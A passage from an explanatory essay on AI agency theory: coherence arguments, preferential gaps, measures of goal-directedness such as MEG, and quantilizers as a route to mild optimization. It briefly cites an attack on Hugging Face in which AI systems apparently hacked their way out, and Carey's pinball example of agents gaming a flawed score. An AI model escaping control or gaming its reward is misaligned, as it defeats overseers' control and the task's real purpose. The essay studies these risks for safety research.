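Under this pressure, the agent might revise its own preferences, its makers might revise them, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. Grace expects a revised agent to resemble the original. If it used to trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on about twelve, and it is unlikely to acquire an unrelated goal such as riding dolphins. Very few agents would be revised into twitching robots. A revised agent will also waste less effort working against itself, so it will push the world more effectively toward the outcomes it favors.

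Grace argued that the pressure toward coherence is limited. An agent that consistently pays more for red balls on Tuesdays is under no internal pressure to change, because its preferences don't contradict each other. The strength of the pressure is also unknown, and people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years under it.

In the comments, Grace and Shah mostly agreed. Grace distinguished an agent that weakly has goals, because outcomes sometimes affect its decisions, from one that strongly has goals and pursues outcomes consistently. The pressure that coherence arguments describe could move the first kind toward the second. Shah accepted this but doubted the step from being intelligent to having even weak goals. AI Impacts' summary page *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that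 there is some pressure toward coherence if an agent already has a minimal amount of goal-directedness.

A comment in *is strong coherence anti natural* makes the bolder claim that once some parts of an agent are coherent and share a purpose, they can win out over the rest. This assumes that the purpose is achievable and that the other parts hinder it less effectively than the coherent parts advance it. Another commenter, replying to Grace, offers some evidence against expecting the most extreme result. People pursue several goals that they can't all maximize, and often settle for less than they could get. Obsession and addiction exist but have not come to dominate.

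Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised the more basic objection that Grace's argument depends on preferences inside the agent, but nobody has explained what these are in a real agent. Grace's attempt roughly defined a preference as whatever tends to produce actions favoring some outcomes over others in many circumstances. That defines preferences by behavior again, which is what Shah had criticized.

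Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game, which fall when a character takes damage, until the character dies at zero. He argued that proving theorems about health points in a class of games wouldn't show that real people have them, even though people do die if they take too much damage. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if a theorem showed that the best way to run an emergency ward involved giving every patient a number that behaved like health points, it would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that such a number could help doctors decide whom to treat first, but thought it would mislead anyone designing an artificial liver.

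Someone judging an AI design is closer to the second position. We can answer Ngo's question for a cost-of-computation agent because its designers wrote down the objective and the rule for maximizing it. Nobody can point to the objective of a large trained neural network in the same way, so the claim that it is "becoming a maximizer" is much harder to test.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

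People often cite "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent without an expected utility representation is liable to follow dominated strategies. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the cited theorems proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities can accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, but they restrict the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

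Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars would make them prefer that pot. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, and the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

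This doesn't contradict the trivial representation, which can still give a deterministic agent with preferential gaps a utility function that its policy maximizes. But that function leaves out the gaps, because it is based only on what the agent does.

Agents like this are vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between that pair and the album, so it may swap the pair for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then swap the album for the egg and end up a dollar poorer.

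However, the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss, which is that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. After swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, the agent refuses to swap the album for the egg alone. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

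The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent can foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X in order to choose later between Y and Z, and it likes Y less than X. The rule now forbids Y, which is a problem only if the agent likes Z even less than Y. But then it likes both Y and Z less than X, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept X.

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can think ahead. If it doesn't know which trades are coming, it might give up the egg and the dollar for a promised album, then find that it can only choose between the egg alone and nothing. The rule forbids both options. Thornley blames the loss on the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. This seems like a fair defense of the preferences, but real agents rarely know every offer in advance.

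The rule also makes an agent's choices depend on what it has refused. An agent with the album may accept the egg if it never had the dollar, but must refuse the egg if it did. As the list of refused options grows, the rule allows fewer options.

Shah objected that "there are no coherence theorems" is true only if "coherence theorem" is defined narrowly, and that the small theorem about A(x, y) is a reasonable counterexample. Thornley replied that this theorem rules out circular preferences but doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah also objected that the point about completeness wasn't new, because the 2018 post had already argued that an agent need not have preferences at all. By the end they agreed on nearly all of the mathematics but disagreed about whether other writers had made a serious mistake.

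The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. But his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps can resist those too. Thornley also thinks the gaps might be a way to train agents that let people shut them down.

### Whether training supplies the missing premise

In a later comment under Shah's post, Yudkowsky argued that strategies that run in circles score worse in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes, so training removes them. Evolution does the same, which is why most animals behave as if they ranked what they want. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove that preference too. As evidence, Yudkowsky cited the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,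 and argued that AI systems with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to hack their way out.

One respondent divided this argument into two premises. The first is that the agent cares mainly about outcomes, and the second is that such an agent, if very capable, will seek things like power and resources. Coherence arguments help support the second premise, but the first requires an argument about training, which Yudkowsky had now given. The respondent thought it was a good argument and expected powerful AI systems to care almost entirely about outcomes, but stressed that nobody has proved they must, so safety researchers can still try to build systems that don't.

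Another commenter complained that "coherence arguments" had always included arguments about training. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the distinction between theorems and arguments about training matters when judging a design. A theorem applies to every agent that meets its conditions, while an argument about training depends on what the developers choose to grade.

Another example from the same discussion is a pretend stock market in a high school, where the students don't care about their pretend money and only want prices to show their favorite numbers, such as 69 or 666. Easy profits would be everywhere, and nobody would take them. A commenter answered that these students would soon run out of money, and that traders who did want money would then set the prices. That is probably right, but it depends on students being unable to trade once their money is gone. Selection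 removes a preference only if acting on it reduces something that selection is based on, such as money in this market.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that AI systems can pursue an outcome through several steps. But a system could do that and still rank other outcomes inconsistently, so the attack is weaker evidence of consistent preferences than it may seem. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticizes attempts to explain the attack by instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. Arepo considers the idea too vaguely defined to have yielded real predictions.

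*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) offers more direct evidence about what language models prefer. It asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted utilities to their answers. A single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better, which supports the idea that coherence can increase without anyone aiming for it. But each question called for a choice, so a preferential gap would have looked much like indifference. And a model that answers questions consistently may not act on those answers when carrying out a task.

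*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) separates models' errors on longer tasks into a systematic part, which recurs from one attempt to the next, and a random part. As models spent longer reasoning and acting, the random part made up a larger share of their errors, and in several settings larger models were more erratic than smaller ones. This kind of incoherence differs from circular preferences, because a model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still pursue them erratically.

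Neither result shows what further training would do. Training a model in many different environments might favor strategies that work in all of them, such as seeking reward. That would help supply Yudkowsky's missing premise, although an agent that seeks reward may care little about the outcomes the reward was meant to measure.

### Mildness under selection

A mild agent can be perfectly coherent. For example, stopping its search after one minute does not make the route planner vulnerable to a money pump.

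An incoherent agent can be far from mild. Suppose a painting robot is choosing how to protect its garage, and it prefers guards to a minefield, a minefield to a high wall, and a high wall to guards. It would keep tearing down one defense to build another, using more resources than a robot that settled on guards. Thornley also warns that agents without an expected utility representation can still be dangerous.

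So a designer needs to know whether selection would remove the mildness. Pressure toward coherence alone wouldn't change the route planner, which is already coherent, but training might. A second minute of thought would still improve the route a little, so training that grades only the route favors two minutes and gradually reduces the planner's penalty for thinking. If training also subtracts 2 points for each minute of thought, one minute remains the best choice.

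The painting robot's three plans show that this pressure can be very uneven. In 10,000 jobs, the ordinary plan would fail about 400 times, the careful plan 10 times and the extreme plan once. Training that counts only failures strongly favors the careful plan over the ordinary one, because it prevents 390 failures. The extreme plan prevents just nine more, and a training run of 1,000 jobs would often be too short to reveal the difference. If training also counted the cost of the guards and the spare paint, the extreme plan would lose to the careful plan once they cost more than 0.09% of a painted car's value per job.

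A quantilizer is more exposed to pressure to become a maximizer. It picks at random among its best plans, so it usually gives up some expected utility by its own ranking. If it treated that ranking as its real preference and could rewrite itself, Grace's argument suggests that it would start taking the top plan every time. Training that graded it on the same score would also push it toward picking from a smaller top fraction, q, of its plans.

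## Limiting what the utility function may depend on

The copied utility function fits any policy because it can depend on everything, including the action the agent takes. A critic can make the claim that an agent is a maximizer more informative by restricting the function. If many policies maximize no nontrivial function under the restriction, then finding one that a particular agent maximizes is evidence about that agent. Researchers have tried letting the function depend only on the final state of the world, barring it from depending on the agent's own actions, and penalizing it for complexity.

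### Only the final state counts

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, an AI Alignment Forum post by johnswentworth (2024), covers the strictest restriction. In its setting, nothing happens by chance, the agent can observe the entire state, and only the state at a fixed final time has value.

Suppose a cart can be in a garage, a hall or a yard, and utility depends only on where it finishes. At every step it can stay or move to either of the other places, and its policy is always to stay. If it starts in the garage, it finishes there even though it could have finished in the hall or the yard, so the policy is optimal only if the garage is worth at least as much as either of them. The same reasoning applies if it starts in the hall or the yard. The policy is therefore optimal from every starting place only if all three places have the same value, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

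Shah's copied function easily fits the cart by giving one point for every step it stays. The restriction blocks this because it allows no points for steps along the way. But an observer has to know the whole policy to see the problem, because a single run that starts and ends in the garage is consistent with a preference for the garage.

The general proof works backward from the final states. Each earlier state is worth as much as the best final state reachable from it. Suppose the agent can go to either A or B from two different states, and it goes to A from one and to B from the other. If its policy is optimal, A and B must be worth the same, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. If a chain of these equalities links all the final states, the policy is optimal only when they are all worth the same. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some unequal values. For example,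 a cart that sometimes chooses the garage over the hall, sometimes chooses the hall over the garage, and never chooses the yard is optimal if the garage and hall are each worth 1 and the yard is worth 0.

johnswentworth concludes that coherence has content when an agent is optimizing something far away in time. The post compares this to an electric field. A suitable arrangement of charges can produce any field, but in a region without charges only certain fields are possible. Similarly, a few rewards along the way do no harm to the theorem as long as there are long stretches without any.

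However, the restriction rules out no behavior if different paths never lead to the same state. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* imagined a building with two doors and two prize rooms, where an agent chooses room A if it enters at the front and room B if it enters at the side. If the final state is just the room, this policy is optimal only if both rooms have the same value. If the state also records which door the agent used, there are four final states, and some assignment of values makes this policy the best one. Another commenter pointed out that if every run starts in the same place and paths never rejoin, any run can be described as the best way to reach wherever it ended.

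By the laws of physics, the exact positions and speeds of all the air molecules in 2050 would depend on whether someone had ever used their little finger, so a rule against using it could be rewritten as an absurdly complicated preference about 2050. The commenter who gave this example called it an irrelevant technicality, because as far as anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same endpoint. That seems right, but it means the restriction works only with coarse descriptions of the state, such as the color of a car, and somebody has to choose them. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the state completely, and its proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state, as almost every real agent is.

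A utility function that depends only on the final state also leaves out things people care about. It can reward a robot for leaving a car pink, but it can't penalize the robot for lying to the owner while painting it, unless the lie affects the final state.

### Leaving out the agent's own actions

A looser restriction lets the utility function depend on the state at every moment, but not on the agent's actions. Such a function can express a thermostat's goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees all afternoon, which no function of the final state can. The restriction rules out the twitching robot's copied function, because that function gives points for twitches. If the state includes only the car and the paint, twitching doesn't change it, so the robot scores the same as any other robot that leaves the car alone.

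But if the state includes the position of the robot's arm, the copied function can be rewritten to give a point for every moment when the arm has just moved. So this restriction also depends on a coarse description of the world.

What the function may depend on also matters for the route planner. If thinking counts as an action and the function may depend only on the route, the planner is not a maximizer, because it turns down a better route. It is a maximizer if the function may also depend on the time spent thinking. A critic and a designer may disagree about whether the planner is a maximizer only because they have different variables in mind.

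### Charging for complexity

Another option is to allow any utility function but treat complicated ones as less plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that simplicity alone is not enough, because a utility function copied from a policy is about as simple as the policy itself. A goal's complexity is informative only when compared with something else.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of explaining a system's behavior. The first treats the system as a device, described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The second treats it as an agent, described by what it optimizes, with some allowance for mistakes. The observer gives each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half. Within each kind, the observer can favor shorter descriptions by halving the weight for each additional bit. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system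 is an agent.

A falling stone could be described as wanting to reach the ground, but Newton's laws predict its curved path more easily. A thermostat is a borderline case because a description of its mechanism is about as short as a description of its goal. For the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, "it wants to win at go" is far shorter than a description of the mechanism, which takes a huge list of numbers. The network reacts to each position without searching ahead, so an agent in this sense doesn't have to plan.

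Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it. Under the agent explanation, its goal was to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the triangle's moves under each explanation, so a lower number means a better prediction.

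| Behavior | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of about 6.9 corresponds to odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, since a rule for turning at walls predicts its path without any goal. The slow trip to the blue balloon is the most relevant case for mild optimization, because the triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed and the agent explanation was still strongly favored.

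These experiments don't test the penalty for complexity, because Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals, none copied from the behavior, and weighted them equally. With unrestricted goals, the method has two problems. If only length counts, a device can consist of a goal plus a general planning program, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Penalizing devices for computing time removes that limit, but the scheme doesn't penalize agents for time spent planning. Almost any device could then avoid the penalty by being redescribed as an agent, and everything might look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the length penalty on utility functions. This may work, but it seems arbitrary.

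Vanessa Kosoy proposed a definition of goal-directed intelligence that charges for computation on both sides. A goal counts only if it is much simpler than any policy that achieves it equally well. Let C be a cost that combines the length of a program with the time and memory it needs. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs such that

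C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D + g

for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, where D measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior that favors simple worlds.

Suppose a delivery robot's goal needs 60 units and its beliefs need 40, and any policy that delivers as many parcels needs at least 500. The robot then has a score of at least 400. If a critic instead copies the robot's policy into the utility function, the function has to do the same computation as the policy, so it also needs about 500 units, and nothing is left for g. The same accounting blocks a copied reward that runs a chess program to check each move, because the reward then takes as much computation as the program. The term D blocks Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which copies the policy into the beliefs.

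The twitching robot can't score highly either, because its own policy is among those that do at least as well, and that policy takes very little to describe. Kosoy conjectured that randomly generated policies would rarely score highly. How hard the score is to compute was also an open question. In its present form, the definition shows why a copied goal is uninformative but doesn't give a designer a practical test.

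### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that researchers have computed, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They note that any such measure needs to exclude copied functions, either by penalizing complexity or by leaving the agent's actions out of what the utility function depends on. They chose the second option. MEG follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system if doing so helps them predict what it will do.

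To calculate MEG for a given utility function U:

1. List every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve.
2. For each level, find the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy.
3. From these, choose the policy π′ that best predicts what the agent does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of random guessing.

As a formula,

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(d) − ln(1/n) ) ]

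where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, d is the option it takes, π′(d) is the probability that π′ gives to that option in the situation at hand, and n is the number of options. The second step covers every level of competence, so an agent can count as goal-directed without being optimal. Using the most random policy at each level avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does.

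In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right. It can tell where the cheese is and goes toward it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The most random policy with the same expected utility also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability this policy assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. For random guessing, the average is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

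A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, while a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because reliable failure counts as evidence too. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this could give a negative score to agents that do worse than chance.

Doubling all the utilities, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the score. Larger problems allow higher scores because they give more chances to observe the agent. For ten independent choices like the mouse's, the maximum is 6.9. An agent that can't affect a goal always scores 0 for it. If an agent's actions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week, provided that the utility function can be any function of the state at each time.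 An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without watching the agent into the distant future.

When nobody knows what the agent's goal might be, the observer can search a whole class of utility functions and report the highest score. That score depends on which class is searched. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the functions may depend on the agent's own actions, and the class is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, they say, measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little. The twitching robot gets the maximum score if the utility functions depend on its own twitches, but 0 if they depend only on the color of the car.

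Unlike the trivial representation, MEG can handle randomizing policies. The robot that twitches left with probability 0.7 scores 0.08 per step for twitching left.

The route planner's MEG depends heavily on which variables the utility function may include. The planner can plan for zero, one or two minutes, for routes worth 90, 93 and 94 points, and it always chooses one minute. If the utility is only the value of the route, the planner's MEG is about 0.09, since an agent trying to get good routes would choose two minutes more often than one. If the utility also subtracts 2 points per minute of planning, the planner is optimal and its MEG is ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for a choice between three options.

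### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and at each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent one extra square up. The goal is worth 10 points, a cliff square is worth −10, and every other square is worth −1. They calculated one score for this reward and another for the best-fitting function of the state that a small neural network could find.

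In the first experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. When the rate of random behavior rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the best-fitting score fell from 26.1 to 2.9. At rates of 0.7 and above, both were close to 0. So an agent that acts mostly at random doesn't look directed toward anything, even when the observer can choose from many possible goals.

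The gap between the two scores at the lowest rate is surprising, given that the agent was mostly pursuing the true reward. It probably arises because MEG models agents as making minor mistakes more often than serious ones. This agent was just as likely to move randomly at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else, so its behavior poorly matches any level of competence at staying alive.

In the second experiment, the researchers made the goal easier by extending the goal region from one square to two, three and then four, along the top row and down the last column. They measured an optimal policy for each size.

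| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true goal | Score for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal fell by about half, with a slight rise at the end, while the best-fitting score barely changed. (With one square, the best-fitting score is lower than the true one because the network's search finds only a lower bound.)

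A simpler case with ten doors shows why. Suppose some of the doors count as the goal, and an agent always uses the nearest of these. If only one door counts, an agent that wants to reach the goal is certain to use it, and the score is ln 10, or 2.3. If four doors count, the goal predicts only that the agent will use one of the four, each with probability one quarter, and the score drops to ln 2.5, or 0.9. But the agent still uses the same door every time, so the narrower goal "use this door" predicts its behavior perfectly and scores 2.3 however many doors count.

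Likewise, the optimal policy in CliffWorld headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted it well. Fewer policies do well on this narrower function, so doing well on it is stronger evidence that a policy is goal-directed.

An agent can therefore look goal-directed even when its goal is easy. A designer can't expect a painting robot to get a low score just because its goal, one pink car, is modest. The best-fitting goal was not the agent's real one, since the agent would have been equally satisfied with the other goal squares. A critic who relied on the fitted function would think the agent had a narrower and more demanding goal than it did.

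### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

All of these methods require the observer to make choices. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On their view, a measurement describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are modified versions of the mouse. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. The same is true if the mouse is replaced by a stone, which can't move, or the cheese by a black hole, which the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the definition is too permissive because every behavior ties for the highest score. But that score is 0, which is most naturally read as no evidence of a goal. The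 black hole case is more interesting because the score could be positive if the utility also depended on which way the mouse went, so the result again depends on which variables are chosen.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just food. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. If every test uses cheddar, "wants cheese" and "wants cheddar" make the same predictions, so no calculation can tell them apart. Tests with different cheeses would help, but some finer distinction would always remain untested.

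They also consider two mice that move at the same time, each trying to get the cheese first. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. MEG's model has one agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. Game theory can represent both mice, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could hold the second mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the environment, but the resulting score would apply only to that opponent.

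In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so. An observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity, maximum entropy or usefulness for prediction, to call some goals meaningful and others not. They consider the choice of principle arbitrary and leave open how to defend one over another.

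Other researchers have recently been more hopeful about telling whether a system really has a goal or only appears to. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behavioral tests with an examination of a model's internal activity. They argue that behavior alone can mislead, because a system may fail at a goal through lack of ability. The language model they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles, but this doesn't mean that it was less goal-directed there.

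One of their experiments shows how a goal can go unnoticed if the test doesn't include it. They put a key in the grid but removed the door it opened. The model reached its destination in 98.9% of runs, so a test that measured only arrivals would have found nothing unusual. But the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key.

An observer can estimate how much assuming a goal improves predictions of an agent's behavior, given a set of variables, an environment and a class of utility functions. Two people who agree on these conditions should get the same answer, apart from estimation errors. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would rather run realistic simulations with several agents and look for features such as persistence. This avoids having to specify a goal in advance,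 but someone still has to decide what counts as persistence and whether the simulation resembles the situations that matter.

An answer that depends on which variables the utility function may include is often enough to address a charge of disguised maximization. A critic who claims that the route planner maximizes something can state whether the utility function may depend on thinking time, and the designer can then check the claim.

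### Directed agents can be mild or extreme

Suppose there are three painting robots. One always carries out the ordinary plan, one the careful plan with a second coat, and one the extreme plan with guards around the garage. If the utility function may depend on the color of the car, the number of coats and the presence of guards, then for each robot there is a function that ranks its plan first. All three get the maximum MEG of 1.10. MEG distinguishes them from the twitching robot, which scores 0, but not from each other.

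Fixing the utility at 1 for a pink car and 0 otherwise doesn't solve the problem. The extreme robot, which always takes the plan most likely to succeed, still scores 1.10, but so does the ordinary robot, which always takes the plan least likely to succeed. The careful robot scores 0.35. Adding a minus sign for doing worse than chance changes the ordinary robot's score to −1.10. This puts the three scores in the right order, but the ordinary robot now counts as avoiding pink cars, even though it succeeds in painting 96 out of 100 cars pink. If the robots could also choose to leave the car white, the ordinary robot's score would change to about 0.19 even if it behaved exactly as before.

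Final-state utilities have the same limitation, because a utility function that depends on both the car and the guards can make any of the three plans optimal. Complexity doesn't reliably separate the robots either, since "make the car as likely as possible to be pink" is at least as simple a goal as "paint the car, add a second coat and stop". We can use these restrictions to tell that a robot is trying to paint a car, but not whether it will post guards to make sure the car is pink.

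## Judging mildness by the outcome

A robot that posts guards around a garage to make sure one car is pink has done something hardly any painter would do. We can object to this without knowing what the robot maximizes. Judged by its outcomes, an agent is mild if what it brings about is not far out in the tail of what ordinary action would bring about. Applying this criterion requires a base distribution to represent ordinary action and a scale for how extreme an outcome is.

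### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed such a scale in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a measure over them, which can be a simple count if there are finitely many. If a fraction p of all outcomes rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved, its optimization power is

log₂(1/p) bits.

An outcome that just makes the top half scores 1 bit, and each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good. The top 1% starts at about 6.6 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20.

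The formula also works for plans ranked by their expected utility. If a painting robot has 1,000 equally likely plans, a maximizer picks the best one and scores 10.0 bits. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 picks one of the best ten at random, so it scores between 6.6 and 10.0 bits, and 7.8 on average.

Bits measure how rare a result is, which can differ from how hard it was to find. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighboring digits may differ, so only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros. Success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce either sequence. In the second, the digits must make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Many more sequences qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, though most people would find the task much harder to program. Yudkowsky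 replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once. The first task would be harder for an agent that tried sequences at random and learned only whether each one passed.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become than it is under a base distribution. The quantilizer in Carey (2019), *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, ranks actions by expected utility and gives each action a above a cutoff the probability D(a)/q, where D(a) is the action's probability under the base distribution. Actions below the cutoff get 0, and the action at the cutoff gets the remaining probability. The quantilizer's probability for any action, Q(a), is therefore at most D(a)/q.

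Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, where harm is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, so at most 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The proof places no other condition on h, so the bound covers harms the designers never thought of.

Suppose that ordinary action does hidden harm worth 0.001 of a painted car on average. In the worst case, one of the 1,000 plans does all of this harm, and it is also the plan that the agent ranks first. That plan then does harm worth a whole car. With some plausible success rates, the results are:

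| Rule for choosing a plan | Average success | Expected hidden harm, worst case | Success minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the base distribution (q = 1) | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.599 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| Always take the top plan | 0.9999 | 1 | −0.0001 |

Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable q. Arbital accordingly describes quantilizing as maximizing expected utility against an adversary who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, within a limit set by the base distribution. A critic can therefore call even a quantilizer a maximizer, but it isn't maximizing a fixed utility function, because the guarantee it maximizes depends on its own probabilities.

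The guarantee fails if actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary plans do hidden good worth 100 and the other half do hidden harm worth 100, so the average is 0. If the harmful plans rank higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from those and does harm worth 100 every time. Carey proves that a weaker bound holds if the hidden benefits are limited. Without such a limit, only imitating the base distribution offers any guarantee. An agent that takes actions outside the base distribution has no guarantee, because nothing limits how harmful those actions are.

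Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using demonstrations by human players. In pinball, for example, an agent can score points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better by the true score than agents trained to maximize the flawed one. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better in a task where a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task in which the guarantee applied. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the base distribution, whereas these agents had to learn an approximation from a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

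### Why the bound weakens over many steps

If an agent quantilizes each step of a task separately, the possible increases in probability multiply. With q = 0.1, a particular action can become 10 times as likely, a particular pair of actions 100 times, and a particular sequence of five actions 100,000 times. In bits, each step allows another 3.3, so five steps allow 16.6.

Suppose a disaster requires five specific actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.1 under the base distribution. Sampling from the base distribution would cause the disaster once in 100,000 runs on average. If each of the five actions makes up the top tenth at its step, the quantilizer causes the disaster every time.

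The bound does not weaken if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps. Each step then does at most 10 times the ordinary harm, so the whole run does too. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions, assuming that harms are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy.

When harm depends on a combination of steps, a designer can keep the factor at 10 by having the agent pick one complete five-step plan from the top tenth of ordinary five-step plans. The designer can also keep it at 10 by raising q to about 0.63 at each step, so that the agent discards only the worst 37% of actions. Both options reduce performance somewhat. Arbital points out that a quantilizer will probably fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable under the status quo.

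### How harm grows with optimization pressure

The 1/q bound limits how much worse an agent's behavior can be than ordinary action, but it doesn't show that stronger optimization would do harm. Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine when it would.

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network has no information about the world or its designer's wishes. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to make the images score well, and the result might look nothing like the world people know. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between the average values of these two cases and call any performance below it catastrophic.

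They then prove that a safe score must contain at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here v is the safety threshold, and ε is slightly above the average value of maximizing the best score chosen in ignorance. The probability p is the highest chance that a capable agent has, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one specific outcome.

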